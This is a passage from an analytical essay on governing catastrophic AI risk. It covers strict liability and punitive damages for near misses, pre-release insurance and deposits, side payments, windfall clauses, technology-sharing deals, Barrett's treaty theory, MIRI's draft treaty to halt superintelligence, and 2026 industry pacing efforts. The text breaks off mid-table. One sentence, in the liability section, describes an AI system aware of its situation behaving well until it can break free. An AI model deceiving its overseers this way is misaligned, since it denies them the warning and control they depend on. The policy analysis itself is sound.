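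Unlike a tax, liability doesn't require officials to estimate the danger of every system in advance, because a developer pays if its system does harm. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developers know more than regulators about making AI safe, and that the prospect of paying for all the harm their systems cause would make them use that knowledge. He disagrees with three other scholars who think lawsuits should mainly fill gaps until regulation arrives.

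American law doesn't currently have that effect. A victim usually has to prove that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of Weil's proposal, explains that not building the system doesn't count as a precaution. Weil wants courts or legislatures to apply *strict liability*, which makes people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. The law already treats owners of pet tigers and people who blast with dynamite this way.

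Strict liability still fails when the harm exceeds what a company can pay, and nobody can sue after human extinction. Anthropic told California lawmakers in 2024 that it favoured "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". Weil replied that this could not deter the worst catastrophes. He proposes making companies pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The developer would compensate them and pay *punitive damages*, an extra sum based on how much worse such behaviour could have been.

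In *28*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024), Weil gave an example of such a risk. His hypothetical system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity. The first danger adds 100 expected deaths and the second adds 8,200, for a total expected harm of $83 billion at $10 million per life. If the system also had a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind, the developer would have to pay $830 billion in damages after that accident for its expected bill to equal $83 billion.

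Few companies could pay that, so the method works only if near misses are common enough to spread the bill across them. Under Weil's rule, if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the most a company can insure. He told Filan that current insurance policies cover at most around $10 billion, although his law paper assumed a limit of $1 trillion.

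| Near misses per catastrophe | Largest catastrophe covered with $10 billion of insurance | Largest catastrophe covered with $1 trillion of insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.1 trillion | $10 trillion |
| 1,000 | $10 trillion | $1,000 trillion |

A catastrophe that killed a million people would cost about $10 trillion, which Weil's proposal could cover in every case except the first. Extinction would cost $82,000 trillion. Even in the most favourable case, the company would bear only 1.2% of that. This is hundreds of times what it would bear now, but less than the 4.2% that the United States bears.

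Near misses may also be rarest for the most serious risks. Weil points out that an AI system aware of its situation could behave well until it had a chance to break free, and so give no warning. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of catastrophe. He would therefore award high punitive damages only when preventing the small accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. If near misses are rare, he thinks governments may need to approve systems before release, much as they approve drugs. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend something similar for a different reason.

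The legal obstacles are considerable. American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, the Constitution limits their size relative to ordinary damages, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to make this change. He is less worried that juries would misjudge the risk, because developers would still face the right incentive if juries overestimated it as often as they underestimated it.

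### Insurance and deposits before release

Liability has the same weakness as a tax on actual damage, because an optimistic developer won't expect to pay. Weil proposes requiring companies to buy insurance before they train or deploy an advanced system, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. A company would then have to convince an insurer that its system was safe enough to cover at an affordable price. But an insurer that can lose at most $10 billion has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $20 billion or ends the world, so compulsory insurance would mostly improve decisions about medium-sized accidents.

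In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan proposes that the first party to deploy should put up its own money. A party bears the shared loss from a catastrophe whether it leads or follows, but it can avoid a penalty that only the leader pays by following. Tan finds that the leader would wait for the planner's threshold if it stood to lose 2D, where D is one party's loss. In the earlier example, with D at 20 and a 20% risk, a penalty of 40 would raise the preemption threshold from 1.25 to the planner's 11.25.

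Tan admits that nobody could post such a sum, because D is the cost of global ruin. He argues that smaller deposits would still help, particularly against disasters that people would survive. In the example, a deposit of 10 raises the threshold to 3.75. If the prize is worth 4, any deposit above 11 would stop the rush. But Tan expects that a party hoping for total dominance might consider even a large deposit worth paying.

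His formula doesn't match the design he describes. In the formula, the leader loses the deposit only if a catastrophe happens, but in his design the leader should lose it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whatever happens next. He chose that trigger because a penalty that depends on extinction would come too late. If the leader is certain to lose the deposit for deploying without a certificate, the deposit needs to be only 2pD, or 8 instead of 40. That is the expected harm to both parties, so the deposit works like a Pigouvian tax that a developer can avoid by getting a certificate. Counting the rest of the world would multiply either figure by about five.

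This makes the deposit more affordable when the risk is small. A company worth $1.75 trillion could perhaps post $82 billion for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. At a 1% chance it would need $820 trillion, so it couldn't deploy without a certificate. That would be the right outcome if the risk estimate were correct. The proposal depends mainly on whether anyone can certify that a system is safe, and on who could make a rival country pay.

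Cross-border lawsuits have a similar gap. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. Even a claim with one victim raised the question of which country's courts should hear it and which country's laws should apply. For larger harms, Tran examines shared compensation funds like those for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries, but thinks rivalry over AI makes agreement on them difficult. Such funds could also compensate victims without making developers more careful. Weil makes this objection to the 1957 American nuclear law, which caps what plant operators have to pay.

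### Laws and bills so far

American AI tax proposals have mostly concerned jobs, wealth and electricity. Faivre and Cen report that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund for workers and infrastructure with contributions from technology firms, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for an AI tax that would account for data centres' energy use. In 2026 Virginia lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use.

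None of these taxes, as Faivre and Cen describe them, sets its rate according to the risk of catastrophe. A one-time tax on existing companies wouldn't reward them for making their next model safer, and an electricity tax would work like a small, flat tax on computing. Taxes are easier to pass than most other laws in the United States, because Congress can pass them with a simple majority under a special budget procedure. Most other laws need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

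The European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive, partly because people harmed by AI have trouble proving their case. It never adopted a separate AI Liability Directive. Weil's plan was still a proposal in February 2026, when Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in which he would argue for strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages. Guerreiro and colleagues think Europe is closer than the United States to the policy they recommend, because the EU's AI Act bans some uses and provides for controlled testing before full deployment, while the United States relies more on lawsuits after harm has occurred.

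## Paying rivals to slow down and sharing the gains

A tax needs an authority that everyone obeys, and rival countries don't have one. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that those who cause a harm and those who suffer it can sometimes bargain instead. In the river example, the factory's fourth shift earns its owner $2 million and does $5 million of damage. The town could pay the owner $3 million to cancel it, and both would be better off. The town would also gain from buying out the third shift, which earns $4 million, but not the first two. The factory would then run two shifts, which is what the planner would choose.

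The result is the same if the factory needs the town's permission. The owner can afford to compensate the town for the first two shifts but not for the others. As long as bargaining is easy, the legal right determines who pays whom, but not how many shifts the factory runs.

### A price for not building

If the risk is 4%, the country with 30% of the benefit and 4% of the harm expects to gain about 0.13 by building, while everyone else expects to lose about 3.13. The others could offer it a *side payment*, a transfer that rewards a party for accepting a restriction it would otherwise refuse. Any payment between 0.13 and 3.13 for not building would leave both sides better off than if the country built. If they split the gain from the deal equally, the payment would be 1.63.

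Other countries could also pay for safety instead of a complete stop. In the earlier example of safety spending, the country stopped reducing its risk at 2.5% because another halving would cost about 0.02 more than it was worth to the country. That halving was worth 1.19 to everyone else, so they would have gained by paying the difference. They could have paid the country about 0.23 to reduce the risk to the planner's 0.1%, and the world would still have received the benefits of AI. But they would need to be able to check that the safety work was real.

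### Why nobody may pay

Each payer would prefer someone else to pay. At the lowest price, 0.13, a country with a sixth of the remaining population would gain by paying alone, because it expects to lose 0.52 if the project goes ahead. China and India are both large enough to gain this way, but each might wait too long for the other to pay. At a price of 1.63, no country would pay alone. Many would have to contribute, and each would be tempted to let the others pay.

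*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds a similar problem among companies that replace workers with AI and so reduce spending on one another's products. A bargain would have to include all the companies, and it would not last. The paper notes that Coase acknowledged that private bargaining breaks down when many parties are involved.

Paying for restraint also rewards threats. At an 8% risk, the country would expect to lose 0.04 by building, so it would not build. But everyone else would lose about 7 if it did, so they might pay it not to if they couldn't tell it was bluffing. A country could also charge more for stopping a more dangerous project. If the risk were 5% instead of 4%, the price that splits the benefit equally would rise from 1.63 to 2.09. Some countries might even start projects just to be paid to stop them.

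Some of the money would go to developers that would have slowed down anyway. In the earlier example based on Fudenberg and Koh, two companies slow down without any payment when the yearly chance of disaster is above 5%. When it is 1%, racing is worth 50 times this year's profit to each company and slowing down is worth 33 times, so each would want a payment of about 17 times this year's profit to slow down. A payer who couldn't measure the danger wouldn't know whether payment was needed.

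Paying one country not to build a system achieves little if another builds the same one. Suppose five countries could build it, each with the same shares as before. Paying all five the minimum they would accept would cost 0.65 in total. The other countries would still find this worthwhile, since a single project would do them about 2.6 in harm. But each of the five could hold out for most of that 2.6, because the deal is worthless if any one of them refuses. As AI becomes cheaper to build, more countries could demand payment.

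Promises are also hard to enforce. A country paid a lump sum can keep the money and resume work. Yearly payments are safer, since the payers can stop them if the country cheats. At a 5% discount rate, 0.0065 a year forever is worth the same as 0.13 paid once. But yearly payments help only if the payers can detect cheating in time and the country trusts them to keep paying.

Finally, many people think whoever creates a danger should pay to remove it. If the United States were the builder, most of the people paying it to stop would be poorer than Americans. No court can give other countries an enforceable right to refuse the risk. If they had one, the United States would have to buy their permission to build. It would offer them at most 0.13 to accept a risk that costs them 3.13, so it wouldn't build, and nobody would pay anything.

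### The Montreal Protocol's fund

Countries have overcome some of these problems before. The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries objected to giving up cheap refrigerants to limit damage that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Rich countries have paid more than $4 billion into the fund.

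Countries also joined because the treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it and because companies had developed substitutes. But the fund's design helped too. Contributions followed a fixed scale, which made it harder for payers to wait for one another. The fund paid for specific changes that inspectors could see, and it later released money in instalments as countries proved they had made cuts.

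Such a fund would be harder to design for AI. A refrigerator factory can switch to another chemical, while a country that gives up superintelligence may have no substitute that offers the same power. The money would also have to go mainly to the United States and China, which could afford to stop without it.

### Pledging the prize in advance

Another approach is to make losing the race less bad. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a *windfall clause*, a promise by AI companies to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues add such a clause to the 2013 race model, mainly in the version where every company knows how capable the others are.

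Suppose each company pledges a share τ (tau) of the prize. Let z measure how much worse a company finds the donations than keeping the money, on the same scale as enmity. The companies then behave as if their enmity were

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τz)

If they pledge everything, this is zero, because the good causes get the whole prize whoever wins and no company gains by cutting safety. The table applies the formula to Bova and colleagues' main example, which has two companies, a μ of 2 and an enmity of 0.5.

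| Share pledged | Risk if z is 0.3 | What each company expects | Risk if z is 0.5 | What each company expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.58 | 23% | 0.58 |
| Half | 14% | 0.62 | 16% | 0.53 |
| All | 0% | 0.70 | 0% | 0.50 |

The companies will agree to pledge everything if z is at most about 0.4. They will accept causes they like less if the race is more dangerous, because they expect a lower payoff without the clause. In the earlier example with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1.5, they would agree even if z were 0.76.

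These results hold only if every competitor signs. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only once all of them have signed, so that none is bound before the others. A single Chinese or American company could therefore block it by refusing.

Companies may also want to leave once they know who is ahead. Bova and colleagues conclude that this would be rare, but their formulas suggest otherwise for the leader. If z is 0.3, a leader that has pledged everything gets a payoff of 0.70. Without the clause, it would get more whenever its lead was above 0.35, as it is in about two-thirds of races. The leader might do better to negotiate a smaller pledge later. A leader that would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.6 could pledge 49% of the prize, take full precautions and raise its expected payoff from 0.60 to 0.85. But a leader far enough ahead to take full precautions anyway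 would gain nothing from any pledge.

### Sharing with the runner-up

Tan's second remedy, after the deposit, gives part of the prize directly to the rival. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, giving the follower a share f moves the first deployment to the threshold that is best for the two parties together when

f = pD/(I + 2pD)

With an investment of 1, a 20% risk and a D of 20, the share is 4/9, or 44%. At that share, the leader breaks even at the same value as the two parties combined, so it no longer deploys when they would together expect a loss.

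| Follower's share | Prize at which the parties rush to deploy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 |
| 20% | 2.1 |
| 40% | 6.25 |
| 44% | 11.25 |
| 50% | Never |

Giving the follower a small share of the prize has little effect. If the prize is worth 4, the follower must get more than 34% of it before the rush stops. The best share rises from 44% to only 47% if D doubles, and to about 49% if the rest of the world's losses are counted as well as the two parties'. A nearly equal split is therefore right over a wide range of estimates of the danger, which is useful because nobody knows p or D.

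Tan also recommends prize-sharing alongside inspections. Inspections can slow a race while both sides are far from winning. But a party that learns its rival is about to win may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence, unless it expects a share of the prize.

### Whether the winner would pay

A winner has less reason to share its gains once the race is over. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The problem is worse in Tan's case, because he assumes that a successful AI would give the winner complete dominance over its rival. The follower needs a share because it would otherwise be powerless, but that lack of power would also leave it unable to make the winner share.

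Doubt about whether the winner will keep the promise weakens it before anyone wins. If companies think there is an even chance that the winner will honour a full pledge, they behave as if they had pledged half. With z at 0.3, the risk is then 14% instead of zero. In Tan's example, an even chance of receiving the promised 44% is worth the same as a guaranteed 22%, which lowers the threshold for deployment from 11.25 to 2.25.

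Rivals could make a promise to share the gains more credible by exchanging stakes in each other's companies before the race ends. A court could more easily protect existing ownership than enforce a promise about future profits. But this would work only if the winner obeyed the court, and a government with a decisive military advantage might not.

### Technology in return for leaving the race

One way around this problem is to start sharing early, while the rival can still respond if the leader stops sharing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes such a deal, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the rival stops trying to build transformative AI.

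In the model, each state's research can produce useful discoveries or accidents that harm both states, and nobody knows which discovery will lead to transformative AI. Under the deal, the leader gives the laggard one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, the race resumes. The deal also reduces accidents, because only the leader does new research and the laggard receives technology that the leader has already tested.

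Cash may not work in the same situation. If the leader only pays the laggard to stop, the gap between them grows until the laggard is too far behind to restart the race and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to resume racing while it still has a chance. The leader foresees that too, so they never reach a deal. In the model, this happens when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. In some other cases, paying in cash works but paying in technology doesn't.

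When the stakes are high, the gap between the leader and the laggard must also be the right size for a deal. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. A leader three discoveries ahead would rather keep its technology, because the laggard poses little threat. Both accept the deal only when the gap is two discoveries. If coming second were much less bad, the leader would refuse the deal at any gap.

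It may be hard to tell how far ahead the leader is. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes between how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level and how many months the leader could pause and still be ahead. A follower that can copy the leader's methods may catch up faster than the first measure suggests. Sharing technology with the follower could help it catch up even faster, so the leader would face a stronger rival if the deal broke down.

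Stafford and Trager cite as a precedent the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop the spread of weapons technology, but other states wanted something in return. The final 1968 version promised them help with peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. It is uncertain how much the treaty contributed to this, because alliances also protected many of these countries, and some studies find that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons.

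Even with the deal, one side still loses the race. In the model, the leader keeps the last discovery, which produces transformative AI, and the laggard suffers the harm of losing. The laggard accepts this because it was unlikely to win anyway. It might refuse if it thought losing would mean permanent domination, or it might demand a share of the gains from transformative AI, which it would have no way to enforce.

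### When sharing weakens useful effort

Bova and colleagues treat each company's capability as fixed, so in their model pledging the whole prize does not reduce effort. In practice, investors would not spend billions on a system whose profits they had to give away. Less investment could be an advantage if the risk is too high, but it would also prevent projects worth building.

Tan's equal split has a related problem. Only the leader pays for the investment, so each party would rather follow. Suppose the prize is worth 30, with the other numbers as before. The leader would expect 7 and the follower 8, but each might wait for the other to invest, and meanwhile neither would get anything. Tan defends some delay by arguing that people can recover delayed benefits but not a ruined world, but people who die waiting for a cure never receive its benefits. The parties could avoid the stand-off by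 splitting the cost of the investment as well as the prize.

Sharing profits can also reduce spending on safety. A company that has no rival and would lose only its profits in a catastrophe does safety work to protect those profits. If it has to give away half of them, the work is worth half as much to it, and with the earlier curve for safety spending, it would leave twice the risk. Letting the company deduct its safety costs before it shares the profits would largely prevent this.

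Governments could instead reward developers directly for being careful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* cites a model by Han and colleagues in which taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk, but only the taxes could slow useful innovation too much.

### Offers so far

Companies have begun to promise a share of their gains to the public. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced that the company would commit 5% of its shares to a new fund if stockholders approved. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% of a set baseline. At the values reported after Anthropic's first day of trading, the 5% stake would be worth between $65 billion and $88 billion.

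The fund resembles a small windfall clause, but it doesn't depend on what rivals do. Its possible uses include donations to nonprofits and payments to groups such as workers who lose their jobs. Even if every competitor pledged 5%, the risk in Bova and colleagues' example would fall only from 23% to about 22%. The company also owns the fund, and the fund's shares gain value when Anthropic does well, so the fund gives nobody a reason to want Anthropic to slow down.

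OpenAI has made similar promises. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that neither company has settled how its plan would work, how open it would be about the money or who would choose the recipients. In November 2026, OpenAI called in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and offered a starting point for shared safety standards. If those standards bound every developer, each would hold back in exchange for its rivals doing the same, without any payment.

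Proposals for sharing between countries are closer to Stafford and Trager's deal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends an international agency that would monitor AI development and promote access to its benefits. It points out that the main powers already see advanced AI as a possible threat to national security, in response to critics who doubt that countries agree enough about the danger. An agency with both jobs could withhold benefits from a country that refused inspection. Losing those benefits would matter most to countries that depend on others for advanced AI, and much less to the United States and China.

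## Treaties that countries would join and keep

No court can make the United States or China sign a treaty, or punish them for breaking one. A treaty between them has to be a *self-enforcing agreement*, one that each member prefers to keep without being forced to. Scott Barrett, who devised the classification of global public goods described earlier, worked out how many countries such a treaty can keep as members.

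### Why large gains can attract few members

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives an example with five identical countries. A country that restrains itself gives up 4 and provides a benefit of 3 to each of the five, including itself, so no country would restrain itself alone. If all five did, each would gain a net 11, for a total of 55.

In equilibrium, only two countries sign the treaty. They gain 2 each, while the three outsiders gain 6 each without contributing. A third country would gain only 5 as a member, so it stays out. Neither member leaves, because the other would then stop contributing too and both would get nothing. The five countries together gain 22 of a possible 55.

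In Barrett's model, the number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by the benefit to each country. The table applies this rule, with the benefit still at 3.

| Cost of restraint | Members | Total gain with the treaty | Total gain if all five took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 22 | 55 |
| 7 | 3 | 24 | 40 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 25 |
| 14 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When countries give up little by showing restraint, two will keep the treaty going by themselves, so the others can safely stay out. When each member must give up 14, four members would each have a net loss of 2 if they continued without the fifth. Each country knows the treaty would collapse without it, so all five join, but they gain very little.

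The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization published a model in which ten countries choose how much pollution to cut. Three join the treaty, which achieves about 12% of the possible gain.

Barrett rules out threats to end all cooperation for good if any country leaves the treaty, because the remaining members would hurt themselves by carrying them out and would prefer to renegotiate. A rule that the treaty takes effect only when all five countries have joined has the same weakness. If one refused, the other four could drop the rule and gain 8 each, and the country that refused would gain 12.

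Trade penalties can change this. Suppose each member's trade restrictions reduce an outsider's payoff by 0.3. With two or three members, the penalty is too small to make anyone else join. With four, the last outsider would get 10.8 by staying out and 11 by joining, so it joins. A rule that the treaty takes effect only after four countries have signed helps it reach four members, because no country has to restrain itself before then. Barrett thinks most minimum-entry rules work by coordinating countries in this way. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no trade penalty for outsiders.

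Other economists dispute how general the result is. Karp and Simon (2012) find that it depends on the specific formulas in earlier models, and that coalitions can be large even when the potential gains are large. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, also get large coalitions if members cooperate only partly, though broad agreements of this kind are shallower and don't last as long. Barrett's model also assumes that all countries are identical. It is therefore better at explaining why countries stay out than at predicting how many would sign a treaty on AI.

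### How AI changes the problem

Far fewer countries can build the most advanced AI than can pollute the air. In Barrett's model, when only two countries are involved, both always sign. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* cites the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which had four members, as an agreement that worked.

One country building a dangerous AI may also be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose restraint is worth 15 to each of the five countries if all take part, and nothing otherwise. A country that stayed out would lose its own 15, so all five join and gain the full 55. But any one country can block the agreement. If restraint cost one country 16, it would refuse unless the others paid it to join.

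How closely AI fits this case depends on how dangerous each project is. If a single project were almost certain to end in catastrophe, restraint by four of five countries would barely reduce the risk while the fifth continued. If each country's project had only an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, restraint by four countries would cut the risk from 23% to 5%. A lone holdout would then enjoy most of the safety created by the others' restraint, as in Barrett's original example.

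The holdout's own project would also endanger it. If the risk were above the threshold described earlier, a country would not want to build alone even without a treaty, so the treaty would mainly have to reassure it that the others had stopped. If the risk were below the threshold, the treaty would need penalties to deter it from building.

Barrett finds that a treaty able to stop countries from leaving can easily stop them from cheating, because a country that cheats can do no more harm than one that leaves. But he assumes that every country can see what the others do. A country that hid its AI could get well ahead before the others reacted, so inspections matter much more for AI than in his model.

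### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing AI. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, which could later admit others.

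The main limits concern the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Allowed |

These limits would not be enough by themselves, because better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues estimate that the amount needed falls about threefold a year. At that rate, training a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take only 10²⁴ in about four years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes frontier AI more capable, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

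To verify the limits, members would first have to find existing chips. Their intelligence agencies and police would look for them using sales records, electricity consumption and whistleblowers. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips, at least until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitors to build into them. Checking the research ban would involve interviewing researchers, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

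Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

In a post answering this objection, MIRI argues that the coalition could stop outsiders from building superintelligence. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory these chips need. So outsiders could not easily replace their chips as they wore out. Members would also forbid their citizens to help banned projects abroad.

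Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing power and, if they were poor, help paying for monitoring. Members would ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out. This is a stronger penalty than the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, because the coalition would also control the equipment an outsider needed to break the ban.

### Secrecy, enforcement and abuse

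A government might still fear that its rival had a hidden data centre. In the earlier example, a country facing a 20% risk, and fearing defeat five times as much as it valued victory, had to be 71% confident that its rival had stopped. Suppose it at first thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as not, and inspections catch cheating nine times out of ten. An inspection that finds nothing then raises its confidence from 50% to 91%, which is enough. If the risk were 12%, it would need to be 93% confident, and the same inspection would not quite be enough.

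Scher and colleagues think such inspections are feasible because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. They doubt that large secret government facilities exist yet, but warn that governments may build them as they recognise what is at stake. A new algorithm would be much harder to detect than a data centre. They concede that the treaty would fail if developers found a way to build AI with few chips.

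That weakness has probably grown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If methods improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, developers could do with 10²⁴ operations what had taken 10²⁶ after two years instead of about four.

The treaty would be hardest to enforce against its two leading members. The draft requires a country that withdraws to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters, but nobody could force a superpower to do so. Scher and colleagues also accept that a country that broke the treaty could move quickly if its chips were still in place. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could delay such a country by a decade or more, but people would lose much of the benefit of today's AI.

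For smaller countries, MIRI proposes sanctions first, then cyberattacks, and finally seizing or disabling hardware. It compares this to the treatment of North Korea and Iran, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. MIRI wants at least as much adherence as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has, but a single holdout that built superintelligence could be enough to cause a catastrophe. MIRI argues more convincingly that AI chips are easier to control than uranium, because many countries can mine uranium while only one company makes the most advanced chipmaking machines.

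AI Impacts suggested that countries might also develop a taboo, like the one against using nuclear weapons. No country has used nuclear weapons since 1945, even in wars against countries without them. But everyone would know about a nuclear attack, whereas a forbidden training run might stay secret, so a taboo could not replace inspections.

The coalition could also abuse its powers. Members could arrest researchers and decide who gets advanced chips, and the United States and China could use these powers to hold back economic competitors. In an emergency, a technical body could change the limits immediately for 30 days unless the council objected. Scher and colleagues respond that a halt would reduce other abuses, because governments could use AI to watch and control people. They also argue that members should keep the research ban as narrow as possible, and their draft protects whistleblowers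 and offers them asylum. These safeguards would do little to restrain the council's two founding members when they agree with each other.

### Company leaders ask for a slower pace

Amodei's essay, published on September 12, 2026, proposes a much milder approach than MIRI's treaty. Companies would keep training models but spend more time making them safe. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger.

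Under his plan, each leading company would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do even if its rivals did not. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Some companies had already slowed down temporarily, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wanted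 governments to make international coordination a top priority.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI also agreed to admit outside evaluators, but that some other technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety themselves.

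Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They accept each company's right to slow down by itself but object to an agreement among competitors, which they say would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their lawyer also argues that private agreements between profit-seeking companies are a dangerous way to control AI.

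Competition law therefore poses the least risk to the kind of restraint that race models predict is least likely to last. Lawfare explains that a company that pauses alone raises little legal concern, because the relevant offence requires an agreement. It describes a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a company would pause work on a model that failed a safety test, and its competitors would then pause work on similar models. The more firmly the companies had to commit in advance, the greater the legal risk.

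Before the lawsuit, a November 2025 paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, described the companies' fear that cooperating on safety would attract competition regulators. One remedy is for the US Justice Department to review a plan and state that it does not intend to challenge the plan. ProMarket notes that the department did this during the Covid-19 pandemic for medical suppliers who wanted to work together. Such a statement makes government action less likely but does not rule it out, and the September suit came from customers rather than the government. Amodei had asked the government to mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them.

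The White House chose a voluntary approach. President Trump had blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On September 29 he and the leaders of major AI companies signed an accord that includes internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no binding rules. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Under Barrett's theory, we would expect an agreement that requires so little to attract broad membership.

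In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed putting limits into law, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A law would avoid the need for a private agreement and bind companies that had not volunteered, but it would not bind Chinese companies.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Amodei still calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. But if the American lead is still around six months, slowing down for a year or two would require either China's cooperation or controls that also slowed China. MIRI's proposal avoids this problem by including China from the start, but China would have to accept inspectors in its data centres.

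The two governments have so far agreed on much less. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help keep either side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not limit what they build.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, but neither government has accepted a limit on training or offered to let the other inspect its chips. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, as past arms control did, and a working hotline would fit that first stage.

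### Whose optimum a treaty would reach

In Barrett's model, the members of a treaty choose what is best for them as a group and ignore everyone else. In the earlier example, the United States and China would accept a risk of 2.8% if they kept 60% of the gain, while the planner would accept 1%. If Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea joined, the coalition would control most of the chip supply, but its share of the world's population would rise only from 21% to about 22%. A coalition can therefore be powerful enough to enforce a ban worldwide while leaving out almost four-fifths of the people whom a catastrophe would harm.

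This matters most when the council decides whether to lift the ban. Suppose the risk starts at 10% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

| Who decides | Risk at which the ban ends | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
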